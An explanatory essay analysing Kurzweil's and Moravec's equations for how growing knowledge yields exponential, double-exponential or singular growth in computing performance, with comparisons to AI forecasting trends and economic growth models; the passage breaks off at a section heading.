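# Does growing knowledge make technology improve exponentially? The assumption that innovations multiply

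## What it means for innovations to multiply

Computers have become faster and cheaper at a roughly constant percentage rate for more than half a century. One well-known explanation starts from the idea that the benefits of inventions multiply. For example, a better algorithm makes any circuit more useful, fast or slow, so its benefit multiplies that of a faster circuit. Inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil put this idea into equations in a 2001 essay and again in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He drew on an exchange with the roboticist Hans Moravec that began in 1999.

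According to the argument, research effort yields discoveries, and each discovery multiplies the technology's performance by some factor. Better performance lets the technology do new things, some of which help with research, so discoveries come faster and the cycle repeats. Performance therefore grows exponentially or faster.

There are four links in this chain, where a link means an assumed mathematical relation between two quantities:

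- effort to discoveries: how many useful discoveries a given amount of research produces
- discoveries to performance: how much each discovery improves the technology
- performance to capability: what people can do with the improved technology
- capability back to research: how far the improved technology speeds up the next discoveries

The links can fail separately. Discoveries in some field might multiply perfectly well while the field runs out of discoveries to make.

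Knowledge, or W, is the stock of know-how relevant to building a technology. Performance, or V, is how well the technology does its job per unit of cost. For computers, Kurzweil defines V as calculations per second per unit cost (the letter stands for "velocity"). Knowledge has no natural unit, so the simplest approach is to count each innovation as one unit. With a linear link, each unit of knowledge adds the same fixed amount of performance. With a multiplicative link, each unit multiplies performance by the same factor, which makes performance exponential in knowledge. Neither definition involves time.

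### Four kinds of growth

Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, whereas linear growth adds the same amount. Something that grows exponentially therefore has a constant doubling time, though that time can be long. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, from Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a bank account that grows at 1% a year and doubles in about 70 years. At 3% a year, a typical rate for a national economy, doubling takes about 23 years.

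In double exponential growth, the percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially. Kurzweil thinks computing has grown this way. By his figures, computer power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by the time he was writing.

A finite-time singularity is more extreme because the solution of the growth equation reaches infinity at a definite date. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), illustrates it with a toy model from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI systems do the research that makes computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes them two years. They now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The intervals sum to four years, at which point computing speed in the model goes to infinity.

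The table starts all four kinds of growth from 1.

| Year | Linear (adds 1 a year) | Exponential (one doubling a year) | Double exponential (1, 2, 4, then 8 doublings a year) | Singular (doublings take 2 years, 1 year, half a year...) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 128 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 32,768 | infinite |

The singular column trails the others at first and catches up with the linear one only in year 3. In the double exponential column, the doubling time halves every year. In the singular column it halves with each doubling, so the halvings come closer and closer together.

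A rising growth rate is therefore weak evidence of a singularity. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after that. If the pattern continues, the quantity grows roughly as e raised to 0.05t², with t in months. This is faster than any exponential but slower than a double exponential, and the quantity remains finite at every date.

The word "singularity" is ambiguous here because futurists also use it loosely for a coming upheaval. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of "technological singularity". One is infinite progress in finite time, which Sandberg says few people, if any, find plausible. He thinks an infinity in a growth model usually marks the point where the model stops applying and something it left out takes over.

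### Logarithms and Moore's law

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so multiplication becomes addition on a logarithmic scale. Equal distances on this scale represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. A 20% improvement moves performance up by 0.079 (the base-10 logarithm of 1.2) wherever it starts. If each unit of knowledge multiplies performance by the same factor, the logarithm of performance increases linearly with knowledge. Exponential growth over time is a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic axis.

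The most famous line of this kind is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) describes it as a long-term trend, not a law of nature. According to Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts*, the average microprocessor had 2,308 transistors in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, which works out to one doubling every 2.03 years.

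In the argument, V is performance per unit of cost, which is not quite the same as transistors per chip. The two rose together as long as smaller chips were also cheaper, but *Is Moore's law dead?*, from the Belgian chip research institute imec, notes that smaller chips are no longer always cheaper.

Whether a technology improves exponentially also depends on the unit used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the scale researchers usually use. But an Elo rating is, up to some constants, the logarithm of a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. As Ord points out, the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Calculations per second per dollar is a fairly natural unit for computers, but the natural unit of capability is much less clear.

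### Ten innovations worth 20% each

Take a machine with a performance of 1 and ten innovations that each improve it by 20%. If the gains add, each innovation contributes 0.2 and the result is 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 3. If they multiply, the result is 1.2 to the tenth power, or about 6.2.

The gap comes from the later innovations. The first contributes 0.2 under either rule. When gains multiply, the second contributes 0.24, which is 20% of 1.2, and the tenth contributes about 1.03, more than the original machine's performance. The rule hardly matters when there are few innovations. After two, performance is 1.4 if gains add and 1.44 if they multiply. After twenty it is 5 or 38, and after fifty it is 11 or about 9,100.

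Whether innovations multiply or add depends on how the parts of the technology fit together. A processor's calculations per second equal its clock ticks per second times its calculations per tick, so if engineers raise each by 20%, calculations per second rise by 44%. By contrast, a small pump beside a large one adds only its own flow, even if engineers improve the large one.

Kurzweil holds that innovations in computing generally behave like the processor. His examples are CMOS (a type of transistor circuit), more efficient wiring on the chip, pipelining (starting on one instruction before the last has finished) and the fast Fourier transform (a quick algorithm for splitting a signal into its frequencies). Independent innovations like these, he writes, "multiply one another's effects". Innovations are independent in this sense if each has the same proportional effect whether or not the others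 are present. Its absolute effect does depend on the others, as the tenth innovation above shows. Kurzweil's four examples come from different layers of the machine, where independence is most plausible. Two ways of improving the same layer might well interfere with each other.

### From growth per innovation to growth per year

Suppose each innovation multiplies performance by 1.2. After n innovations, performance is 1.2 to the power n times its starting level, so it grows exponentially with the number of innovations. Its growth over time depends on how often innovations arrive. Performance grows 6.2-fold a year if ten arrive every year, but only about 1.8% a year if ten arrive every century.

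Even if every innovation multiplies performance by the same factor, performance may not grow exponentially over time. Suppose each innovation multiplies performance by 1.2, but the first arrives in year 1, the second in year 2, the third in year 4 and the fourth in year 8, with the elapsed time doubling each time. The tenth then arrives in year 512. The annual growth rate falls towards zero, and performance rises roughly as the fourth root of time.

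So performance grows exponentially over time if innovations also arrive at a steady rate and each multiplies performance by the same factor. A steady rate isn't enough if the gains shrink too fast. Innovations that improve performance by 20%, 10%, 5% and so on, halving each time, never lift it above about 1.46 times its starting level, however many arrive. More generally, the growth rate of performance is the number of innovations per year times the average logarithm of their factors, and only that product has to stay constant. A field whose discoveries get smaller can therefore keep up its pace by making more of them.

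This account does not include feedback, the assumption that better performance speeds up the growth of knowledge, and exponential growth does not require it if the link is multiplicative. In Moravec's baseline case, as Sandberg recounts it, a constant number of unassisted humans add to knowledge at a constant rate, and performance follows Moore's law. If better computers start to speed up the humans' work, growth becomes faster than exponential. With a linear link, the same steady supply of knowledge would give only linear growth, and exponential growth would require feedback. How much the fourth link matters therefore depends on whether the second is multiplicative or linear.

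AI development is a real case close to the ten-innovation example. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that every leading AI company regularly finds "compute multipliers", ideas that let it train an equally good model with less computation. Many are small, about 1.2 times, some are about 2 times, and a rare few are about 10 times. He guessed that the total came to about 4 times a year. If such gains multiply, a factor of 4 takes between seven and eight small ideas or two medium ones, and a single 10-times idea is worth more than a dozen small ones. Growth per year therefore depends on both the growth per innovation and how often innovations are found.

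Amodei also cited an earlier estimate, from 2020, of 1.68 times a year. He thought progress had probably sped up, but the older figure covers only algorithms and leaves out other gains in efficiency and hardware, so we can't tell from the two figures how much of the difference is acceleration.

Innovations also rarely arrive at a steady rate from one year to the next. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips rose by 49% a year on average from 2023 to the end of 2025. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, after which performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. An exponential trend fitted to such data averages over these jumps, and three years contain very few of them.

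### Why AI forecasters care

Different links in the chain currently show different kinds of growth. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), the computation used to train leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Another measure of capability is growing exponentially. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, finds that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles about every 196 days. The two measures cover much the same systems, so whether a forecaster projects linear or exponential growth in capability depends on which measure they extend.

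The choice of curve can move a forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a 33-parameter model that predicts when AI will reach a milestone called the Automated Coder. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. One parameter governs whether task length grows faster than exponentially. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this parameter alone could shift the milestone from 2028 to 2049. It argues that the model should not be that sensitive and offers a simpler one with eight parameters. For comparison, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months of new evidence and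 revised judgement.

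## How Kurzweil and Moravec derived growth from knowledge

### Two assumptions and an exponential

Kurzweil's derivation takes only a few lines. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* he starts with a linear link between performance and knowledge:

V = c₁W

Here W is knowledge, V is performance and c₁ is a constant. Twice the knowledge gives twice the performance. He then adds feedback:

dW/dt = c₂V

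The left-hand side is the rate at which knowledge grows, so computers that are twice as fast add to knowledge twice as quickly.

Kurzweil calls these "initial observations", but both are assumptions, and he gives little support for them. He notes that algorithms accumulate bit by bit and compares this with the view of some evolutionary psychologists that the brain consists of many modules that evolved incrementally. This suggests that knowledge builds up over time, but it gives little reason to think that performance is proportional to knowledge. He bases the feedback assumption on the general idea that better computers help people design the next ones.

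The rest is calculus. Substituting the linear link into the feedback equation gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge grows in proportion to itself, like a bank balance that earns interest. The solution is

W = W₀ exp(c₁c₂t)

where W₀ is the knowledge at the start and exp(x) means e raised to the power x. Performance is proportional to knowledge, so it grows exponentially too. If c₁c₂ is 0.35 a year, for example, both double about every two years. Nothing in the derivation fixes the two constants, so it yields a constant doubling time but leaves the length of that time open.

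The feedback equation has no term for human researchers. It assumes that all new knowledge comes from computing, which describes the early decades poorly. In *celebrating*, an anniversary selection of his essays, Kurzweil (2020) recounts that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, whereas computers now work out many details of the next generation's design. Yet by his own figures, performance was already growing exponentially when engineers designed computers on paper. With a linear link and hardly any feedback, a steady research effort would have produced roughly linear growth. So either the link was steeper than linear, or the research effort was growing.

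### Growing resources and a second exponential

A constant growth rate also can't reproduce the shortening doubling times that Kurzweil saw in his data. He therefore brings in N, the resources that people devote to computation, and assumes that N grows exponentially:

N = c₃ exp(c₄t)

Knowledge now grows in proportion to the total amount of computing, which is the resources multiplied by what each unit of resources buys:

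dW/dt = c₂NV

Substituting as before gives dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃ exp(c₄t) W. The percentage growth rate of knowledge is c₁c₂N, and it rises exponentially because N does. The solution has one exponential inside another:

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) exp(c₄t)]

This is a double exponential. The table separates what Kurzweil puts into the model from what comes out.

| Equation | In words | Status |
|---|---|---|
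| V = c₁W | performance is proportional to knowledge | assumption |
| dW/dt = c₂V | knowledge grows in proportion to performance | assumption |
| W = W₀ exp(c₁c₂t) | knowledge grows exponentially | consequence |
| N = c₃ exp(c₄t) | resources grow exponentially | assumption |
| dW/dt = c₂NV | knowledge grows in proportion to total computing | assumption, in place of dW/dt = c₂V |
| W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) exp(c₄t)] | knowledge grows double-exponentially | consequence |

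Feedback generates only one of the model's two exponentials. The other comes from assuming that N grows exponentially. Sandberg objects that it isn't clear why N should grow independently of knowledge, W. Knowledge presumably helps the economy that pays for computing, in which case N should depend on W.

Kurzweil's own prose supports the objection. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) describes a "positive feedback loop" in which people put more resources into computing as it becomes more cost-effective. Resources therefore depend on performance in his description, but only on time in his equation. If resources (N) rose in proportion to performance (V), knowledge (W) would grow at a rate proportional to W squared and become infinite at a finite date. Sandberg thinks any positive feedback from knowledge to resources would have this effect. That is slightly too strong, because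 knowledge would still grow as a double exponential if resources grew only with its logarithm.

The equations also fit Kurzweil's figures badly. His doubling time fell from three years in the early twentieth century to one year in 2005, so the growth rate tripled. In the model the growth rate is proportional to N, so resources should also have tripled. Kurzweil puts them at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005, which implies more than $300 billion a year in the early twentieth century, decades before anyone built an electronic computer. Real spending must have grown far more than threefold. That is consistent with the doubling times only if each calculation now yields much less new knowledge, or each piece of knowledge much less performance, but the model holds both constant. The derivation therefore gives the right kind of curve for Kurzweil's data, but growing resources can't fully explain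 that curve.

### Moravec's exponential link

The linear link was a retreat from a bolder one. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had argued in 1993 that progress would become far faster once greater-than-human intelligence was driving it. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, tried to put this into mathematics. He assumed that each added unit of knowledge improves miniaturisation by a constant factor, and memory and speed with it. In units that he chose to avoid constants, this is

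V = exp(W)

In Moravec's model, each unit of knowledge multiplies computer performance by e, or about 2.7. If human researchers add knowledge at a steady rate, performance therefore grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, even if better computers don't speed up research. When Moravec instead assumed that computers produce the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, performance became infinite at a finite date.

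Moravec himself called the assumption that V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic", but explained that he had been thinking of independent innovations. A better sorting algorithm might halve the computation a job needs. RISC, which builds processors around simple instructions, might get twice the computation out of the same number of gates, the small logic circuits that make up a chip. CMOS might fit twice as many gates into the same space.

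A chip with all three improvements does eight times as much sorting. The factors multiply because each innovation doubles a different ratio: gates per unit of chip area, computation per gate, or sorting jobs per unit of computation. The product of these ratios is the number of sorting jobs per unit of chip area. Moravec added two newer advances in chip manufacture, copper wiring and silicon-on-insulator (an insulating layer under the transistors that reduces unwanted capacitance). Each piece of knowledge, he wrote, "more or less multiplies the effect of all of the others", so computation would grow exponentially with the number of innovations.

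He then took much of this back. New discoveries often dilute the benefit of older ones or make them obsolete, he conceded, so treating innovations as independent "doesn't work in general". He also noted that searching through a growing body of knowledge may take more and more computation.

Moravec gave no examples of obsolescence, but Kurzweil's account of computing history contains a good one. In the 1950s engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could go no further without losing the vacuum, and transistors took over. The engineers' knowledge of small tubes was presumably of little use for transistors, but other knowledge, such as algorithms, carried over. In Kurzweil's equations, however, all knowledge would carry over, because W only accumulates and every unit counts equally towards performance.

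Moravec then tried weaker links between V and W than V = exp(W). Several still produced a singularity, and growth became exponential only with V = W. Kurzweil adopted this last link, apart from the constant.

### A second route to the double exponential

Kurzweil also took part of his mathematics from the discussion that followed, in which Vinge joined him and Moravec. Sandberg recounts that Kurzweil found it hard to justify theoretically a growth rate equal to knowledge raised to a power greater than 1. Any such power leads to infinite knowledge at a finite date. He thought he could justify a milder, logarithmic term, which he derived from networks.

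The argument runs as follows. If the number of internet users doubles, the internet becomes more valuable to each of them, but not twice as valuable. Kurzweil suggests that the value to each user grows with the logarithm of the number of users, n. The total value is then n log n, since there are n users to benefit. This is less than the n² that Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* Kurzweil applies the same form to knowledge, with the constants left out:

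dW/dt = W + W ln W

The growth rate of knowledge is now 1 + ln W, which increases as knowledge accumulates, and the result is again a double exponential. (Kurzweil prints the solution as W = exp(eᵗ). The exact one is exp(eᵗ − 1), as Sandberg has it, which is smaller by a constant factor of e and has the same shape.)

This version has an advantage over the one with N because the second exponential arises inside the model. But the network term is hard to defend on its own. The value of a network to its users is different from the growth rate of a stock of knowledge, and Kurzweil doesn't explain why the same formula should apply to both. He introduces the term just after remarking that trends to date match a double exponential, so he seems to have worked backwards from the curve to a term that would produce it. That is a legitimate way to build a model, but it means the curve can't also be evidence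 for the term.

### How cautious is the linear link?

In the 2001 essay, two years after Moravec's note, Kurzweil used much the same examples for a new purpose, to argue that V = c₁W is "actually a conservative assumption" because innovations in general improve performance by a multiple. The 2005 appendix repeats the passage and adds the fast Fourier transform, which makes the list match Moravec's almost item by item. Both lists have CMOS, an improvement in wiring, a processor design (RISC for Moravec, pipelining for Kurzweil) and an algorithm (sorting for Moravec, the Fourier transform for Kurzweil). Neither the essay nor the appendix includes Moravec's caveat about obsolete and diluted knowledge.

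The assumption is called "conservative" because, if a weak assumption already gives exponential growth, a stronger and more realistic one can only give faster growth. This reasoning has two problems.

Under the stronger assumption, each innovation multiplies performance. If performance also drives the growth of knowledge, then knowledge W grows at a rate of the form Cᵂ, where C is a constant greater than 1. Kurzweil considers this equation in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* and points out that it has a singularity. He rejects it because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of apparently finite matter and energy. He therefore needs the linear link, or something close to it, to keep the model finite. He can't consistently claim that innovations multiply without limit, that computing speeds up research in proportion to its power, and that knowledge stays finite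 at every date. Moravec's caveat would have given him a natural reason to drop the first claim, because it explains why innovations might multiply for a while and then interfere with one another.

The other problem is that a linear link may be too optimistic. It is cautious if innovations mostly multiply. But if new knowledge mostly replaces or dilutes old knowledge, performance could rise more slowly than in proportion to W, and the same feedback would then give less than exponential growth. Neither Moravec's 1999 note nor Kurzweil's two derivations contains any measurement that would rule this out. All three rely on lists of innovations chosen because they multiply.

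How cautious the link looks also depends on how one measures knowledge. If we measure it by the logarithm of Kurzweil's W, his linear link becomes Moravec's exponential one, and his feedback equation makes knowledge grow by a constant amount each year, which is Moravec's case of people working steadily without help from computers. The two models then give the same curve for performance over time, so performance data alone can't distinguish them. To do that, one has to fix the unit of knowledge some other way, such as by counting innovations. Kurzweil implicitly does so when he describes each independent innovation as "a linear increment to knowledge". But in that unit his own examples contradict V = c₁W, since each of them multiplies V rather than adding to it.

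### The slip in the 2001 essay

The 2001 derivation starts from the same assumptions as the later one, but its final formula is wrong. After including the growing resources, Kurzweil arrives at

V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t)

where Ca, Cb, Cc and Cd are constants and the symbol ^ means "to the power of". He describes this as a double exponential. However, raising a power to a further power multiplies the exponents, so the formula simplifies to

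V = Ca × Cb^(Cc × Cd × t²)

This is an exponential of t squared. Its growth rate is proportional to t, so the rate rises by the same amount each year, whereas the growth rate of a double exponential rises by the same percentage each year. Kurzweil in effect misplaced the brackets, writing the equivalent of (2^t)^t instead of a double exponential such as 2^(2^t).

| t | (2^t)^t, which equals 2^(t²) | 2^(2^t) |
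|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 512 | 256 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| 5 | about 34 million | about 4.3 billion |
| 6 | about 69 billion | about 18 billion billion |

The two expressions are equal at t = 2 and t = 4, and the exponential of t squared is larger in between, so they are easy to confuse over a short stretch. After t = 4, the double exponential grows much faster. Between t = 5 and t = 6 it doubles 32 times, while the exponential of t squared doubles 11 times.

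The formula also fails to solve the essay's own equations, which require the growth rate to rise in proportion to N, and therefore exponentially. A smaller flaw is that Kurzweil's 2001 essay defines knowledge as an integral that starts from zero at time zero. Taken literally, this means there is no knowledge at the start, so there is no computing power to create any, and both stay at zero forever. The 2005 version corrects both flaws. It begins with a stock of knowledge W₀, and its solution is a genuine double exponential.

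Kurzweil based his forecasts on a separate equation, not the faulty formula. He gives this equation a few lines later, fitted to twentieth-century computing data, and it really is a double exponential. For 2023, it gives about 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000, which is roughly his estimate for a human brain and the source of his date for matching one. The error does affect the claim that theory and data agree, because the theory as he had worked it out in 2001 led to a different kind of curve from the one he fitted.

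### Later versions

Kurzweil has since stated the multiplicative idea more broadly. In the 2020 selection, he writes that innovators "seek to improve things by multiples" and that "Innovation is multiplicative, not additive". Much of the surrounding text already appears in his contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004). The selection applies the principle to technology in general, whereas the 2005 derivation applied it to a handful of advances in computing. The argument for it is also weaker. The first quotation describes only what innovators aim for, and any single improvement can be expressed as a multiple. Independence requires that a change that made one machine 20% faster would have done the same for a different machine, and expressing the gain as a percentage doesn't show that.

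Kurzweil opened *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) with a version of the law that relies on feedback alone. In this version, information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next stage easier to design. In 2001 he had applied the law more broadly, to all technology and any evolutionary process. He also now describes ordinary exponential growth. His graph of the computing power that a dollar buys is a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, and he gives a doubling time of about sixteen months. In 2001 and 2005 he gave a doubling time of one year and expected it to keep shrinking. He adds that rates of change will not become infinite and that he means "singularity" as a metaphor.

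Kurzweil has become more specific about the feedback. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* quotes his prediction that taking humans out of AI development "will unlock stunning rates of progress", because computers work so much faster than people. This implies that human researchers have been holding progress back. The 2005 equations don't include this bottleneck, because in them knowledge already grows in full proportion to computing power. To represent his prediction, the equations would need to include human researchers, as Moravec's did in 1999 in the case he considered most realistic. In that case, people keep working at a steady pace, and the contribution of computers gradually overtakes theirs.

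## How the growth curve changes when the assumptions change

Kurzweil's exponential curve follows from two assumptions, that performance rises linearly with knowledge and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to performance. Changing only one of them usually changes the curve.

The table shows six pairings of a link with a rule for how fast knowledge arrives. "Steady" means people add one unit of knowledge per unit of time (dW/dt = 1). "Feedback" means knowledge grows at a rate equal to performance (dW/dt = V). All constants equal 1, and every case starts with a performance of 1 and the same inflow of knowledge.

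| Link | Arrival of knowledge | Performance over time | Performance at t = 0.9 | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V = W | steady | 1 + t | 1.9 | linear |
| V = W | feedback | exp(t) | 2.5 | exponential |
| V = exp(W) | steady | exp(t) | 2.5 | exponential |
| V = exp(W) | feedback | 1/(1 − t) | 10 | singularity at t = 1 |
| V = W² | feedback | 1/(1 − t)² | 100 | singularity at t = 1 |
| V = √W | feedback | 1 + t/2 | 1.45 | linear |

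In the first four rows, growth is linear if the model has neither a multiplicative link nor feedback, exponential if it has only one of them, and singular if it has both.

The last row has diminishing returns, so doubling performance takes four times the knowledge. Knowledge then grows with the square of time and performance grows only linearly, even though feedback is at full strength. With milder diminishing returns, where performance rises as knowledge to the power 0.9, performance eventually grows like the ninth power of time, which could look exponential over a short record.

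### When every innovation doubles performance

If each innovation doubles performance and people make one innovation a year, performance after ten years is 1,024 times its starting level.

Now suppose that the rate of innovation is proportional to performance, starting at one a year. If W counts the innovations so far, then V = 2^W and dW/dt = 2^W. The solution is

V = 1/(1 − t ln 2)

which becomes infinite at t = 1/ln 2, or after about 1.44 years. The first doubling takes 0.72 years, the second 0.36 and the third 0.18. This is Solomonoff's toy model again, with a faster start.

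The calculus treats innovation as a continuous flow, so a half-finished innovation already speeds up its own completion. If only finished innovations help, the first takes a full year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The singularity then moves to two years, and the twenty-first innovation would have to take about thirty seconds.

Ord examines such step-by-step loops in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He proves that a singularity requires the durations of all the rounds to add up to a finite time and the gains to add up without limit. Beyond that, the size of each gain hardly matters. If the rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, there is no singularity, however large the gains.

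Suppose no innovation in the example can take less than a week. The seventh would otherwise have taken under six days, so from then on performance doubles once a week, which is exponential growth again but much faster than before. Ord thinks such a minimum is likely in AI research, because designing and training a new system takes time. A multiplicative link with feedback could therefore produce exponential growth, but the rate would depend on the shortest possible research cycle, which doesn't appear in Kurzweil's equations.

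### Exponents slightly above 1

With V = W², knowledge grows at a rate of W to the power 2. One might hope that a smaller exponent would be harmless. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed that it isn't. He wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n, so that a large n means an exponent just above 1, and solved

dW/dt = W^((n+1)/n), which gives W = (n/(n − t))^n

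if W starts at 1. The solution becomes infinite at t = n. An exponent of 2 gives a singularity at t = 1, an exponent of 1.1 at t = 10, and an exponent of 1.01 at t = 100. As the exponent approaches 1 the date recedes, and only at exactly 1 does the singularity vanish and leave the ordinary exponential.

Suppose knowledge starts out doubling every two years. One unit of time is then about 2.9 years, so an exponent of 1.1 leads to a singularity in 29 years, and an exponent of 1.01 leads to one in about 290 years. At first, the curve looks much like an exponential. With an exponent of 1.1, knowledge is only 5.5% above the exponential at t = 1, but it is about seven times as large at t = 5 and more than a million times as large at t = 9.

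Economists had met the same difficulty in models where capital, rather than knowledge, drives growth. In one family of these models, growth is exponential only if output rises exactly in proportion to capital. Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, asked what happens if output rises as capital to the power 1.05 instead. A 20% increase in capital then raises output by a little over 21%, a difference that he thought might be undetectable in data. Yet if a country invests a tenth of its output and its capital is worth about one year's output, output becomes infinite in about 200 years. For that to take a million years, the exponent would have to be about 1.00001. Even slightly diminishing returns, on the other hand, rule out permanent growth. Solow thought it far-fetched to expect output to rise exactly in proportion to capital.

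Growiec argues in *Beyond the Linearity Critique* that steady exponential growth in any growth model requires a knife-edge condition, one that must hold exactly. That applies to the combination of a multiplicative link and a steady inflow of knowledge. If performance V feeds back even very weakly, so that knowledge W arrives at a rate of V to the power 0.01, performance becomes infinite at t = 100. Weakening the link doesn't necessarily prevent this. Moravec found in 1999 that with full feedback, where knowledge arrives at rate V, performance still becomes infinite in finite time for V = exp(√W), and even with a fourth root in place of the square root.

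Yet some real quantities have grown at a steady percentage rate for a very long time, such as American output per person, which has grown at about 1.6% a year since 1830. Horii (2023), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, notes that the standard explanations assume an exponent of exactly 1, for which he knows of no concrete evidence. His alternative explanation relies on how statisticians measure growth. They compare adjacent years at the same prices and then chain the results together. Measured growth can therefore stay constant without exponential growth in the number of goods or in any good's quantity or quality, provided that a constant number of new goods appears each year, each good gets cheaper after its introduction, and people spend less and less on the oldest goods. So steady exponential growth in the data need not come from a finely balanced feedback loop.

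### The narrow band below a singularity

Some equations in the narrow range between an exponent of 1 and any higher exponent have solutions that outgrow every exponential but remain finite at every finite time. Kurzweil's second derivation of the double exponential, dW/dt = W + W ln W, is one of them.

Adding up the doubling times shows why. If knowledge grows at a rate proportional to W, every doubling takes equally long, so infinitely many take forever. If the rate is proportional to W², each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many take a finite time. With the logarithmic term, the nth doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n. There is no singularity, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... has no limit, but the sum increases very slowly.

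A small change to the equation is therefore enough to bring the singularity back. Moravec wrote the equation as dW/dt = W(1 + ln W) and raised the term in brackets to a power. A power of 2 puts the singularity at t = 1, and a power of 1.1 puts it at t = 10. Kurzweil's double exponential holds only if the value of a network to each user grows with the logarithm of its size and no faster. He offers the logarithm as a reasonable estimate, which is a much weaker claim than the equation requires.

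Ord is more sympathetic to this form, which he thinks is plausible where the two factors have separate sources. For example, researchers might add to progress in proportion to their number, while each benefits slightly from the others' work. He also points out that the band becomes much wider if research proceeds in rounds that each take some minimum time, because every faster-than-exponential equation then has a finite solution.

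### Is infinite knowledge a good reason to reject an equation?

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil rejects all exponents above 1 because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite. He rejects the multiplicative link with feedback for the same reason.

But finite matter and energy would limit Kurzweil's own curves too. Suppose knowledge can't exceed 10⁸⁰ times its starting level (10⁸⁰ is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe). If all the curves start at the same level and growth rate, the ordinary exponential reaches this ceiling at t = 184, the double exponential at about t = 5.2, and the singular curve with an exponent of 1.1 just before t = 10. Kurzweil's preferred curve, the double exponential, therefore reaches the ceiling sooner than a singular curve that he rejects as impossible. None of these equations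 can hold forever in a finite world, but that is no reason to prefer one of them for the next few decades.

Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011), in *The singularity as a phase transition*, criticise Kurzweil on similar grounds. They take a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date to mean that growth must switch to a different pattern before then. Their example is a 1960 paper by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, who found that world population had followed a hyperbola that would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The hyperbola had described the past well, but population left it around 1970, decades before the predicted singularity.

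Kurzweil's other reason is that trends to date match a double exponential, but the data don't clearly favor that curve. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) fitted several curves to six long series on storage, bandwidth and computing speed. They rejected the plain exponential for all six but couldn't distinguish a hyperbola with a singularity from a double exponential or from two exponentials joined end to end.

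In a 2007 paper that Sandberg discusses, Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen choose their growth equation in advance by setting two requirements: knowledge must never become infinite at a finite date, and it must never have been zero at a finite date in the past. If knowledge grows at a rate proportional to a power of itself, an exponent above 1 fails the first requirement and an exponent below 1 fails the second. In the square-root row of the table, knowledge was zero at t = −2. Only an exponent of 1 meets both requirements, so exponential growth follows from them alone. Sandberg replies that a simplified model doesn't have to hold for all time. This seems right, and the reply works equally well against Kurzweil.

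### Is the exponential a safe lower estimate?

Kurzweil calls the linear link conservative because, he says, innovations multiply. He is partly right. If the true link gives at least as much performance as the linear one for any amount of knowledge, and feedback is equally strong, the true curve can never fall below Kurzweil's exponential.

With a multiplicative link, however, the true curve is then the singular one, which he rejects. He can avoid it only by giving up one of the two assumptions, and the comparison depends on both.

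If he gives up full feedback, performance can grow more slowly than an exponential even when innovations multiply perfectly, because they may arrive less and less often. If he instead gives up the claim that innovations keep multiplying, the link could flatten to something like the square root, and growth would be linear, as in the last row of the table. The exponential remains a lower estimate only if the assumptions fail enough to remove the singularity but not enough to slow growth below an exponential. That might be true of computing, but the remark that innovations multiply doesn't establish it.

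### Knowledge has no agreed unit

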